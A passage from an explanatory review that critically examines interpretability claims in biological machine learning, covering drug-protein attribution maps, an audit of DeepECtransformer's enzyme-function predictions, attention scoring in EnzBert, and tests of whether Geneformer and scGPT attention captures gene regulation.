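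Mahindran and colleagues give 4 ångströms as the usual limit for direct contact. The shares at that distance, 13% and 11%, are about what one would expect if touching the protein made no difference. This estimate is approximate because the overlap is an average over more than 30,000 drug-protein pairs in each dataset, while the distances come from a few hundred complexes. But the team kept only complexes in which the four methods shared at least one atom, which should raise the expected share and make 13% even less remarkable.

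The 76% is far above that range. Atoms other than hydrogen rarely come within 2 ångströms of each other unless they are chemically bonded, and even in a hydrogen bond the two heavier atoms are usually almost 3 ångströms apart. The figure therefore probably describes a small and unusual group of atoms. The effect could still be real, perhaps involving the strongest hydrogen bonds, but it doesn't show that the heat maps highlight contact atoms in general.

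The individual examples have the same problem. In the drug bosentan, all seven chosen atoms touch the receptor, while in one kinase ligand four of eight touch the protein. Drugs often sit in deep pockets with protein on most sides, where many of their atoms touch it anyway. If 80% of a drug's atoms touched the protein, seven atoms picked at random would all touch it about 21% of the time, and four of eight would be fewer than expected by chance. If only half did, seven of seven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

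Mahindran and colleagues also found that the chosen atoms tend to lie at the edge of the molecule, and took this as a sign that these atoms are part of the surface that meets the protein. The finding also suggests a simple baseline of choosing the outermost atoms without a model. If that rule finds as many contacts as the four methods do, the heat maps add nothing beyond it.

### What agreement between methods is worth

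Mahindran and colleagues treat atoms as more reliable when all four methods choose them. If each method independently chose half of the atoms at random, all four would choose 1/16 of the atoms and at least one would choose 15/16, for an overlap of 1/15, or 0.07. The observed overlap of 0.15 to 0.16 is about twice that.

But the four methods are not independent, because they all use gradients of the same model. Gradient SHAP is integrated gradients averaged over several slightly different reference inputs, so these two methods should choose nearly the same atoms. If they count as one, the overlap expected by chance from three independent methods is 1/7, or 0.14, which is close to what Mahindran and colleagues observed. The methods agree more clearly on the highest scores. For the top 10% of atoms, the overlap was 0.014, compared with about 0.004 for three random choices, but the shared gradients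 could explain this agreement.

Lamens and Bajorath recommend comparing methods when there is no ground truth. In their example, two versions of SHAP explained the same correct prediction for the same molecule, but one gave a ring a positive score and the other gave it a negative one. A chemist who had seen only one of the maps would have had no reason to doubt it. Agreement between methods is less informative, because faithful methods should all highlight a shortcut if the model relies on one, as the two best methods did in Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' experiment.

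For the same reason, the 2026 results are compatible with those from Bonn, even if the enrichment is real. In Mahindran and colleagues' model, one network processes the drug, another processes the protein, and the model combines their outputs only at the end. It receives no information about which atoms touch. It can still learn that drugs with a certain ring tend to bind kinases strongly, and that ring may well be the part that fits into the kinase. A heat map that shades the ring would then correctly show what the model used and also match the structure, even though the model had learned only which fragments strong binders have in common.

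The model was less accurate on unfamiliar data, which fits this explanation. For kinases, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was 0.87 on a random split and 0.49 when the test drugs had new core structures. For the receptors, it fell from 0.82 to 0.37 when the test proteins were new. Mahindran and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their model using the random split, where training and test data overlap most.

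Neither a measured structure nor agreement between methods can establish that a highlighted group of atoms causes the binding. An atom can touch a protein and still contribute little to holding the drug in place. Bajorath writes in *AI in the natural sciences* that establishing the cause usually requires chemists to make the proposed molecule, along with others that contain the highlighted group, and measure their activity.

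## Enzyme function: attention on active sites, errors in new predictions

Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Biologists know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have tested the functions of only a small fraction in the lab. Databases label most of the rest by copying the recorded function of a well-studied protein to others with similar sequences.

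Biochemists classify enzymes with four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers. For example, malate dehydrogenase is EC 1.1.1.37. The first 1 stands for enzymes that move electrons between molecules, and the next two numbers narrow the type of reaction. The last number identifies the substrate, the molecule that the enzyme acts on. Lactate dehydrogenase, which carries out nearly the same reaction on lactate, is EC 1.1.1.27.

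The reaction takes place in a pocket called the active site, where a handful of residues catalyze it. Many enzymes also hold a cofactor, a helper molecule such as NAD, which carries electrons. A model that predicts EC numbers should plausibly attend to the catalytic residues, so they are a natural standard for judging its attention maps.

When a gene duplicates, one copy can keep the original function while the other takes on a new one. The resulting proteins, called paralogs, often keep similar sequences and active sites, so copying a function label from one to the other can produce an error.

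### Attention on malate dehydrogenase

In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) presented DeepECtransformer, which predicts EC numbers from a protein's sequence. They used 22 million enzyme sequences with 2,802 different EC numbers and held back a random tenth for testing. The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, followed by layers that pick out local patterns. If the network gives no answer, the program searches for a similar enzyme and copies its EC number.

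To see what the network had learned, Kim and colleagues averaged the attention weights on each residue, separately for each head. No residues stood out in the first layer, so they used the second. In malate dehydrogenase from *Escherichia coli*, the high scores fell on the active site and on the residues that bind NAD. The pattern was similar in the corresponding enzyme from a flowering plant. The training data did not mark any of these sites, and they concluded that the network "relies on functional motifs of enzymes to predict EC numbers".

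They also looked for common patterns across many enzymes. For each head, they cut out the 16 residues around the highest score, then grouped similar stretches. This gave up to five motifs for each of 2,547 EC numbers. The motifs for malate dehydrogenase lay in the enzyme's two known domains, but these domains make up nearly the whole protein, so almost any stretch would have landed in one of them. Comparing how often the motifs and random stretches of the same length contain catalytic residues would have given better evidence. Showing that the network relies on the motifs would require changing them and checking whether the prediction changes.

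Kim and colleagues then applied the model to 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions were poorly understood, and it predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. They tested three of these in vitro, using purified protein outside the cell. They chose the three at random, one from each of three enzyme classes, from proteins that were likely to dissolve and that their earlier methods could not label. All three showed the predicted activity.

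One of the three was YciO, which the model had labelled as an enzyme that helps to modify RNA. Kim and colleagues used attention to check whether the network had learned YciO's functional regions or was relying only on its similarity to known sequences. The motifs highlighted by attention matched a protein family defined by the predicted function, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned more than similarity.

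### An audit of 453 predictions

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and knew that this label was wrong. The error prompted her and her colleagues to check the other predictions (Thomas, 2025, *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*). In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked 453 of them individually, using databases, published experiments and the chemistry that *E. coli* is known to carry out.

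| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in the UniProt database | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong, function belongs to a paralog | 42 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 77 |
| Wrong, same EC number repeated across proteins | 126 |

In total, they judged 166 predictions correct (37%) and 245 inconsistent with the evidence (54%). Of the 136 correct predictions that were not new, 121 had the same full EC number in UniProt, which was also the source of the training data. The version that Kim and colleagues trained on already contained 87% of those 121, so the model may have memorised them. Publications not included in UniProt supported the three remaining successes.

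Some of the errors would be obvious to a specialist. The model labelled one *E. coli* protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It gave another protein the same function as a known *E. coli* enzyme, but mutants without the known enzyme completely lack that activity. They should have kept some of the activity if the other protein did the same job.

The model gave 12 proteins the same label, histidine kinase, which is a common type of sensor protein in bacteria. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to frequent labels when it detects nothing informative in a sequence.

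Some of the 245 rejections are better supported than others. Published evidence contradicts the predicted label in the 119 cases that were not repeats. The audit counts all 126 repeats as wrong, although it concludes only that most were errors, based mainly on protein family. Excluding the repeats still leaves 119 contradicted predictions, compared with three that were correct and added something to UniProt.

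The audit also covers unusually hard proteins, the ones that decades of work on *E. coli* had left unexplained. The model did much better on its own test set. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, averaged 0.81 across EC numbers, compared with 0.54 for a search for similar sequences. But that test set came from a random split, which can leave near-copies of training examples in the test data, and such near-copies had raised the reaction predictors' scores.

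### YciO and TsaC

The model gave YciO the label of its paralog TsaC. TsaC combines threonine, bicarbonate and ATP into an intermediate that the cell needs to modify some of its transfer RNAs, the molecules that bring amino acids to a growing protein. The model scored this prediction 0.91, much higher than those for the other two proteins tested in the laboratory (0.63 and 0.61).

The test-tube result looks strong or weak depending on the comparison. Kim and colleagues compared YciO with published values for the corresponding enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and found YciO 6 to 13 times as active. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared it with *E. coli*'s own TsaC at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions. They reported rates of 0.14 nanomolar per minute for YciO and 2.8 micromolar per minute for TsaC, which makes TsaC 20,000 times as fast.

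An activity that weak could be left over from the two proteins' common ancestor, or YciO might have a different natural substrate or need a missing partner, as the audit suggests. Contamination with TsaC is another possibility, because Kim and colleagues produced YciO in *E. coli* cells, which also make TsaC, and measured a by-product of the reaction. If the 20,000-fold figure is right, one molecule of TsaC for every 20,000 of YciO would have been enough to explain the result.

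Experiments in living cells don't depend on either comparison. Deleting *tsaC* kills *E. coli* even though *yciO* is still present, and *Conservation and Diversification of tRNA t6A-Modifying Enzymes* reports that the corresponding gene from *B. subtilis* or yeast rescues the cells. According to Thomas, *E. coli* needs TsaC even when it makes extra YciO. *Synergistic use of plant-prokaryote comparative genomics for functional annotations* reports that yeast without its own version of *tsaC* lacks the RNA modification. Adding *E. coli*'s *tsaC* restored the modification, but adding *yciO* did not.

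Nobody knows yet what YciO does. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found that its active site is largely the same as TsaC's, but its surface has a large positively charged patch that nearly all YciO proteins share and TsaC proteins lack. RNA is negatively charged, so the patch may hold RNA. In many species, the *yciO* gene also lies next to the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA, the RNA inside the machinery that builds proteins. They therefore suspect that YciO has a role involving ribosomal RNA.

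The other two predictions tested in the laboratory fared better. The audit accepts the prediction for YgfF, which an older classification of its protein family also supports. YjdM had more than twice the published activity of a known enzyme with the predicted function, but the audit calls its role uncertain, partly because its gene is rarely near the genes that such an enzyme would work with. All three proteins passed their in vitro tests, but only one of the predicted functions has clearly held up. An in vitro test shows what a protein can do under the conditions in the tube, and an enzyme can often carry out reactions that are not its function in the cell.

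### Why attention on a shared active site is weak evidence

The attention map of YciO could not have exposed the error, because YciO and TsaC share most of their active site. Suppose a map highlights the active site in 90% of proteins that perform TsaC's function, and also in 90% of paralogs that kept the site but have a different function. Seeing such a map would then not change the odds that a protein has TsaC's function. Telling the paralogs apart requires looking at the residues that differ, such as those in YciO's charged patch.

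The map may still have accurately shown what the network relied on. If the network labelled YciO because of the motifs YciO shares with TsaC, the map was correct, and the mistake was to treat those motifs as proof of the function. In that case the network had learned something real about the protein family, but not enough to tell its members apart.

DeepECtransformer can tell some paralogs apart. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the model predicted malate dehydrogenase. Kim and colleagues made the protein and confirmed the prediction. The two kinds of enzyme have similar active sites, so the model must have used some difference between them. But attention on the active site would look much the same for either prediction, so it would not show what that difference was.

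The model probably succeeded there and failed on YciO partly because both dehydrogenases have many labelled examples. YciO's true function is unknown, so it has no EC number and no examples, and the model could only give it another enzyme's label or none. The training sequence most similar to YciO also carried TsaC's label. This sequence may well have been a relative of YciO that a database had labelled by similarity. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite earlier estimates that this practice mislabels up to 80% of the members of some protein families. If that happened here, the test set probably contains the same mistake, and the model is scored as correct for repeating it, much as RXNMapper was when it shared an error with its reference maps.

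A more informative experiment would change the sequences. Replacing TsaC's catalytic residues should destroy its activity, so a model that relies on them should no longer predict that activity. One could also gradually substitute residues typical of YciO into TsaC and see when, if ever, the prediction changes.

### Sharp and flat profiles

de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also asked whether an explanation could warn of a wrong prediction. They applied the attribution method LIME and averaged the importance of each position over the proteins in a group. For correct predictions, a few positions stood out, often catalytic residues or parts of conserved domains. The profiles were nearly flat for paralog errors, for other errors and for repeated labels. They concluded that the model was not making use of the sequence when it got the function wrong.

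This would be a useful warning sign, but averages are weak evidence for it. Position 120 in one protein usually has nothing to do with position 120 in another, so averaging over many unrelated proteins flattens the profile even if each protein has sharp peaks. The audit uses the label "correct" both for the three new successes and for all 166 correct predictions, so the profile with the peaks may come from only three proteins. If it does, the contrast could be mostly an effect of averaging. Scoring how flat each protein's profile is, and calculating an AUROC for how well the scores separate wrong predictions from correct ones, would avoid the problem.

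YciO does not fit the pattern well. It counts as a paralog error, so its LIME profile should be flat, but its attention map highlighted the motifs of the TsaC family. The averaging may have hidden its peaks, YciO may be an exception, or the attention map may have highlighted residues that the prediction hardly depended on. Comparing YciO's own LIME profile with its attention map would help to decide between these explanations.

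Kim and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. The page for *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* on Sciety, a site that collects comments on preprints, has two questions from readers and no response from DeepECtransformer's developers. *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of those developers, repeats the claim that attention scores revealed the importance of active sites and cofactor-binding sites. It does not mention the audit, which had not yet appeared in a journal when the review went to press.

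### Attention scored on 992 enzymes

Two malate dehydrogenases are too few to show that attention generally finds active sites. *Predicting enzymatic function of protein sequences with attention* (Buton, Coste and Le Cunff, 2023) tested this on 992 enzymes from a database in which experts record the catalytic residues. These make up 1.16% of all residues, or about five of the 439 in an average enzyme.

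Their model, EnzBert, is a protein language model that they trained further to predict EC numbers. They tried 13 ways of combining its attention maps into one score per residue. The simplest method worked best, which was to average all the heads in all the layers, then average the attention that each residue receives from the others. (Averaging every head worked badly for protein contacts.) They chose the method for EnzBert on the same 992 enzymes that they used to report its performance, which favours it slightly, but nearly all the variants based on attention received did well.

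Buton and colleagues report an "F-Gain" of 96.05% for this method, compared with 91.44% for LIME, the best of the established methods, and 69.85% for randomly shuffled scores. The 96.05% does not mean that attention finds nearly all the catalytic residues.

F-Gain is a rescaled version of F1. For a map, precision is the share of marked residues that are catalytic, and recall is the share of catalytic residues that the map marks. F1 is their harmonic mean:

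F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, introduced the rescaling because ordinary averages of F1 scores are misleading. If π is the share of true cases, the F-Gain and its inverse are:

F-Gain = (F1 − π) / ((1 − π) × F1)

F1 = π / (1 − (1 − π) × F-Gain)

With π = 0.0116 and an F-Gain of 0.9605, F1 is 0.0116 / (1 − 0.9884 × 0.9605), or 0.23. The table shows F1 values calculated the same way for other methods that Buton and colleagues tested. The last row follows from the formula alone.

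| Method | F-Gain | Plain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, average of all heads and layers | 96.05% | 0.23 |
| LIME | 91.44% | 0.12 |
| Attention, last layer only | 85.62% | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.70% | 0.06 |
| Attention rollout | 76.77% | 0.05 |
| Shuffled scores | 69.85% | 0.04 |
| Marking every residue | 50.00% | 0.02 |

When true cases are this rare, the F-Gain scale makes every method look good. Even marking the whole protein scores 50%. The scale also understates attention's lead, since 96% and 91% look close although attention's plain F1 is almost twice as high.

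An F1 of 0.23 could mean, for example, that 23% of the marked residues are catalytic and that the map marks 23% of all catalytic residues. The map would then miss most catalytic residues, but if residues were marked at random, only 1.16% of those marked would be catalytic.

Attention looks even better when only the two highest-scoring residues in each enzyme are counted, with an average F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for LIME. In an enzyme with five catalytic residues, getting one of the two right gives an F1 of 0.29, and getting both right gives 0.57. So, very roughly, one of the two top residues is catalytic. That would happen by chance in about one enzyme in 40. This result is much stronger evidence than a few selected pictures, and it supports the claim that attention in such models tends to fall on catalytic residues.

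The results vary a lot between enzymes. In one of the best cases, an enzyme that makes NAD, the two catalytic residues had the two highest scores. In the worst case, an aldehyde dehydrogenase, the only catalytic residue ranked 887th out of 907. Two of that enzyme's ten highest-scoring residues were at binding sites, and both were cysteines, the amino acid that one of TapeBert's heads also focused on.

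### Catalytic residues and conservation

A model that finds catalytic residues may still fail to predict an enzyme's exact function. Buton and colleagues trained a version of EnzBert on older data and tested it on newer proteins with less than 40% sequence identity to the training set. Its average F1 was 0.65 for the first part of the EC number and 0.26 for the complete number. BLASTp, an older sequence-comparison program, scored 0.44 and 0.21. Paralogs often differ only in the last part of the EC number, where the model is weakest. The attention average, like rollout, also gives the same map whichever EC number is being explained.

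Shuffled scores are an easy baseline to beat. Catalytic residues rarely change during evolution, because most changes would disable the enzyme, so a program could find many of them by marking the most conserved positions in a family, without predicting any function. Buton and colleagues do not include this baseline. They also leave out EnzBert's attention before its training on EC numbers, although Vig and colleagues had already found heads that favour binding sites in models trained only to fill in residues.

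*Semi-supervised retrieval of functional residues through the integration of protein language models* (Dickson, Mouline and colleagues, 2026) compared conservation with attention and four attribution methods on eight datasets, including catalytic sites, binding sites and whole domains. The researchers measured conservation by entropy, which is zero if every related protein has the same amino acid at a position and highest if all 20 are equally common. They estimated entropy either from related sequences or from a language model's predictions for hidden amino acids.

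Dickson and colleagues found that, in most cases, conservation scores based on entropy identified the annotated residues better than explanations of a model they had trained to predict protein function. The main exception was a set of short motifs that vary a lot between related proteins, which attribution methods identified best. They used attention only from the last layer, which in EnzBert did much worse than the full average, so their results don't show whether EnzBert's best map beats conservation. They do show that any such comparison should include conservation.

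They also developed a way to look for residues that matter for one particular function. They trained one language model with a protein's known functions as an extra input and one without, then measured how much the extra input reduced the entropy at each position. This comes closer to what is needed for paralogs, because the entropy at a residue conserved for some other reason should change little when the model is given the function. But the method requires the function as an input, so it could not have corrected YciO's label by itself.

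Papers still base claims on single examples. *EnzymeHunter* (2026) combines attention with gradient scores and shows two enzymes in which the highest scores cluster around known active and binding sites. It calls one of them, *o*-succinylbenzoate synthase, a clear validation because the residues that hold a magnesium ion score highly. But that enzyme belongs to the enolase superfamily, whose members hold magnesium in much the same way and catalyse many different reactions. High scores at those residues would also make sense if the model had predicted the wrong reaction.

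## Gene regulation: attention in models of single cells

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a nerve cell and a liver cell use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and usually builds a protein from the copy. Proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA near a gene and raise or lower the number of RNA copies made. GATA1, for example, switches on genes that a developing red blood cell needs. Transcription factors also regulate one another, forming what is called a gene regulatory network. Biologists hope to find the main regulators in diseased cells, and treatments that return the network to normal. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, by the developers of a model called Geneformer, notes that traditional ways of mapping these networks need a lot of data, which is lacking for rare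 diseases and for tissues that are hard to sample.

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Two genes are co-expressed if their counts rise and fall together from cell to cell. Co-expression is easy to measure, but it doesn't establish that one gene regulates the other. The genes for copying DNA and the genes for separating chromosomes are both active in dividing cells, so their counts would correlate even if neither group regulated the other. Coevolution in proteins has the same problem, since two positions can vary together just because both touch a third.

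Silencing one gene and measuring the rest gives better evidence. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), researchers guide a protein to a chosen gene, where it stops the gene from being copied into RNA. They can silence different genes in different cells of one culture and then sequence the RNA in each cell. If silencing GATA1 changes another gene's RNA count, that gene depends on GATA1, though perhaps only through other genes.

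### The claim about attention

Geneformer (2023) and scGPT (2024) are transformers trained on about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Geneformer's input is a list of a cell's active genes, ordered by scaled expression (RNA count), while scGPT also receives the expression values themselves. Both models learn by predicting hidden parts of their input. Because their tokens are genes, their attention maps have a row and a column for each gene, like a table of a regulatory network, and a large weight between a transcription factor and another gene looks like a regulatory link.

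According to Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, the original papers on both models present gene networks inferred from attention as a key application. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* states that both models use attention to infer regulatory relationships. Another review, *Foundation models in omics research*, states that Geneformer encoded a hierarchy of gene interactions in its attention during training, and suggests that such models implicitly reconstruct regulatory networks. The developers of the newer model *Nicheformer* found that its middle layers concentrate attention on specific genes, and they think this probably captures relevant biology.

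Geneformer's developers also have evidence that doesn't depend on attention. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, its lead author describes using the model to simulate the loss of genes. The simulations pointed to a transcription factor in heart muscle cells, and experiments confirmed that the cells need it to contract with normal force. That result supports the model's usefulness but doesn't show that a large attention weight between two genes means one regulates the other.

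### Predicting which genes respond

In February 2026, Kendiukhov tested whether attention in a later, 316-million-parameter version of Geneformer predicts which genes respond when researchers silence another gene. The data came from K562 cells, a line derived from a leukemia patient's cells. Kendiukhov scored each pair of genes by their attention weight in layer 13, averaged over the layer's 18 heads and over 2,000 untreated cells. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 beforehand, using brain cells, which avoided picking the best of 18 layers after seeing the results. For each of 280 silenced genes, an AUROC measured how well the attention scores ranked the genes that responded above those that did not.

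Attention scored 0.704 on average, and plain correlation between the two genes' expression in the same untreated cells scored 0.703. Training on many millions of cells gave attention no advantage over a statistic that can be calculated without a model.

Both did much worse than three properties of the responding gene alone: its variance from cell to cell, its average expression, and its dropout rate (the share of cells where sequencing detects none of its RNA). The table also shows results for RPE1, a retinal cell line.

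| Score | AUROC, K562 | AUROC, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (layer 13 in K562, layer 15 in RPE1) | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change from adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

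A prediction based on variance is the same whichever gene the researchers silence, so it contains no information about links between genes. It does well because a gene with a high and variable RNA count is more likely to show a detectable change, whatever the cause.

An invented example shows how such a property can be mistaken for a link. Suppose the attention weights between any silenced gene and four others, W, X, Y and Z, are always 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, because W varies most and Z least. Silencing gene A changes W and X. Attention ranks both above Y and Z, so the AUROC is 1.0. Silencing gene B changes W and Y. Attention correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a changed and an unchanged gene, so the AUROC is 0.75. The weights are identical for A and B, yet the average AUROC of 0.875 suggests that the model has learned what each gene regulates, and a heat map of A's row would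 shade its two targets most strongly. Ranking the four genes by variance gives the same 0.875, so adding attention to variance improves nothing.

The last three rows of the table show direct tests of this. For K562, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression to predict from the three gene-level properties whether a gene responds when another is silenced. The data covered 559,720 gene pairs, 2.8% of which were responses. Adding attention left the model's accuracy practically unchanged on silenced genes it had not been fitted to. The result was much the same with a more flexible model, and when the responding genes in the test were also new.

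A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026, journal version from July) also includes an artificial dataset with planted regulatory links. There, adding pair scores to the gene-level properties raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. This rules out a broken procedure, but the artificial data were much easier. Kendiukhov had rescaled the genes so that variance could not predict the targets, which left room for the pair scores to raise the AUROC almost all the way from chance to perfect. In the real data, gene-level properties already reach 0.895, so attention could contain a weak regulatory signal that adds too little to notice.

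Averaging the heads may also hide information that individual heads contain. Averaging every head in ESM-2 gave poor contact maps for proteins, although ten of its heads held good ones. A regression over all 324 of Geneformer's heads, like the one Rao and colleagues fitted for protein contacts, would be a fairer test of what its attention contains. *scPRINT*, which introduces a rival model, goes further and averages all of Geneformer's heads to extract networks.

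These results don't contradict a weaker version of the original claim, that Geneformer's attention reflects a hierarchy of more and less central genes. Centrality is mostly a property of single genes, so attention could reflect it even if the map were useless for finding out which gene regulates which.

### Where attention beats correlation

Across 1,251 silenced genes in RPE1 cells, attention clearly beat correlation. Its lead was 0.118 in layer 6, 0.090 in layer 15, and 0.036 in layer 13, the layer Kendiukhov had chosen in advance. Correlation did better in K562 cells with CRISPRa, which makes a gene more active instead of silencing it. Over 77 genes, correlation scored 0.65 and attention 0.55.

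The RPE1 result is weaker evidence for the developers' claim than it appears, because attention's lead over correlation nearly disappears once gene-level properties are taken into account. Kendiukhov compared each gene that responded with genes that did not respond but had similar expression, variance and dropout. After this matching, attention scored 0.568 and correlation 0.561. Attention probably did better before the matching because it follows variance and expression level more closely than correlation does.

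Matching reduced attention's score less in K562 cells, to 0.609, compared with 0.574 for correlation. Attention still added nothing beyond the gene-level properties, which suggests that the matched genes still differed somewhat in those properties.

### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a database of published links between transcription factors and their targets. Switching off the top five, ten or 20 heads left the AUROC at 0.703 or 0.704. Switching off the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.10). Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

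That conclusion depends on what the AUROC measures. After some heads have been switched off, it measures how well the attention weights identify the genes that respond to silencing. It does not measure how accurately Geneformer performs its own task, which is to fill in hidden genes. The experiment can therefore show whether this information in the attention map depends on the chosen heads, but not whether Geneformer relies on those heads for its predictions.

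Some of the results may also be true by construction. Switching off all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. So did disabling the feed-forward step, which follows attention in each layer, in layer 15 or in layers 13 to 15. The original score of 0.704 is layer 13's, so Kendiukhov probably measured attention there throughout. If so, none of these changes could have affected the score, because a transformer computes its layers in order and had already computed layer 13's attention weights. Disabling the feed-forward step in layer 8, which comes before layer 13, did change the score, by 0.005.

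The comparison with random heads is fragile too. Switching off 50 random heads had no significant effect (p = 0.35), although switching off 20 did, so the harm probably depends on which heads are drawn.

One measurement did use Geneformer's own output. Kendiukhov replaced the attention weights in ten heads with equal weights and measured how much the output changed. The change was 23 times as large for the ten top-ranked heads as for ten random ones. The paper uses this result only to argue that its interventions were strong enough to affect the model. But this test is the closest of the group to an ordinary ablation, and it suggests that the heads matching known regulation matter more to Geneformer's predictions than random heads do. Part of the difference may arise because the top-ranked heads are in late layers, so changes to them pass through fewer layers before reaching the output.

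The July version repeats the experiment on scGPT and measures how well the model's attention matches TRRUST. Switching off the 20 top-ranked heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, but results varied so much between random sets that the differences between top-ranked and random heads mean little. Kendiukhov concludes that the information is spread over many heads. This is plausible for the attention map, but the experiment again does not show which heads scGPT needs for its predictions.

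### Known regulatory links in different layers

Attention does better when tested against links that biologists already know. In Geneformer's layer 15, attention scored an AUROC of 0.750 against TRRUST, a database of regulatory links, compared with 0.649 for correlation. Attention matched a database of protein interactions best in the first layer, at 0.640. That match declined in later layers, while the match with TRRUST tended to improve. Kendiukhov concludes that early layers mainly encode protein interactions and late layers mainly encode regulation.

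This fits poorly with the February paper's title, which says that attention captures co-expression. When Kendiukhov controlled for how strongly each pair of genes was co-expressed, 97% of attention's association with TRRUST remained. Controlling for gene-level properties had a much larger effect, lowering attention's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, while correlation's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. So attention contains a good deal of information besides co-expression, but much of it concerns single genes. The February paper's supplement acknowledges that gene-level properties are the main confounder, and the July version's narrower title says only that attention adds nothing to these properties for predicting responses.

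Another check also suggests that attention's match to TRRUST reflects properties of single genes. Some transcription factors have many known targets, and some genes have many known regulators, so a score can match TRRUST fairly well by favouring these genes. When Kendiukhov shuffled the known links but kept the number of links per gene the same, attention still scored 0.63, compared with 0.66 for the real links.

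The July version reports a more encouraging result for nine transcription factors with at least four known targets among the genes studied. Attention in the last layer ranked their targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.672, and the score was above 0.5 for all nine. This result needs the same gene-level baseline as the other tests, because well-studied targets may simply be highly expressed genes. In RPE1 cells, the average over 54 transcription factors was only 0.559.

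Even an AUROC of 0.750 is of little use for finding new links. TRRUST contains 175 links among the 2,000 K562 genes in the test, which form about two million pairs. At this AUROC, each known link ranks behind about half a million pairs outside the database, on average. Some of those pairs may be real but unrecorded links, but in every layer that Kendiukhov examined this way, the 1,000 pairs with the most attention included none of the 175.

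On brain cells, attention scored 0.524 against the same kind of reference, about the same as two programs designed to infer gene networks, GENIE3 (0.523) and GRNBoost2 (0.526). All three scores are close to chance, which may be partly because the reference database combines links from many tissues.

### Grouping cells by state

A regulatory link may be active in only one type of cell, so averaging attention over a mixed sample could hide it. Kendiukhov proposes a method called Cell-State Stratified Interpretability, which groups cells with similar internal vectors, scores every pair of genes within each group, and keeps each pair's highest score. It is supposed to recover known links up to 1.85 times as well as pooling all the cells.

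Suppose two genes have a link score of 0.6 in a group of 100 immune cells and 0 in 900 other cells. Averaging within each group keeps the 0.6, but averaging over all the cells gives 0.06, which would probably be too low to stand out among thousands of other gene pairs.

Both versions of the paper attribute the 1.85-fold gain to brain cells, but the same figure appears in the supplement for artificial data with six planted cell states, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. In a test built on real blood cells, the gain was 1.16-fold, from 19 to 22 of 22 known links, and was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.053). With Geneformer's attention in brain cells, grouping raised the AUROC by at most 0.060 in any layer and made no difference in layer 13, the best layer. The July version also describes the score within each group as a correlation between expression values, so much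 of the evidence for grouping may not concern attention.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attention weights are only part of what a transformer computes, so regulatory knowledge could be elsewhere in the model. In a March follow-up, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for it in the internal vectors of both models. Kendiukhov is the sole author of all these studies, so they are not independent checks on one another.

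Geneformer represents each gene in a cell as a vector of 1,152 numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. One explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more patterns than its vectors have numbers. Even a vector of two numbers can represent three patterns if each has its own direction and they rarely occur together. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate such patterns. The version in this study works in three steps:

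1. It converts the 1,152 numbers into 4,608 new ones: h = W₁(x − μ) + b, where x is the vector, μ is the average vector, and W₁ and b are learned.
2. It keeps the 32 largest entries of h and sets the rest to zero. The result is z.
3. It rebuilds the original vector as x̂ = W₂z + μ, where W₂ is also learned.

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Only 32 of the 4,608 entries are available for any one vector, so each entry, called a feature, tends to specialise in a recurring pattern. To interpret a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activate it most and checked whether they overlapped with gene sets in five databases. One feature in Geneformer's first layer responded most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

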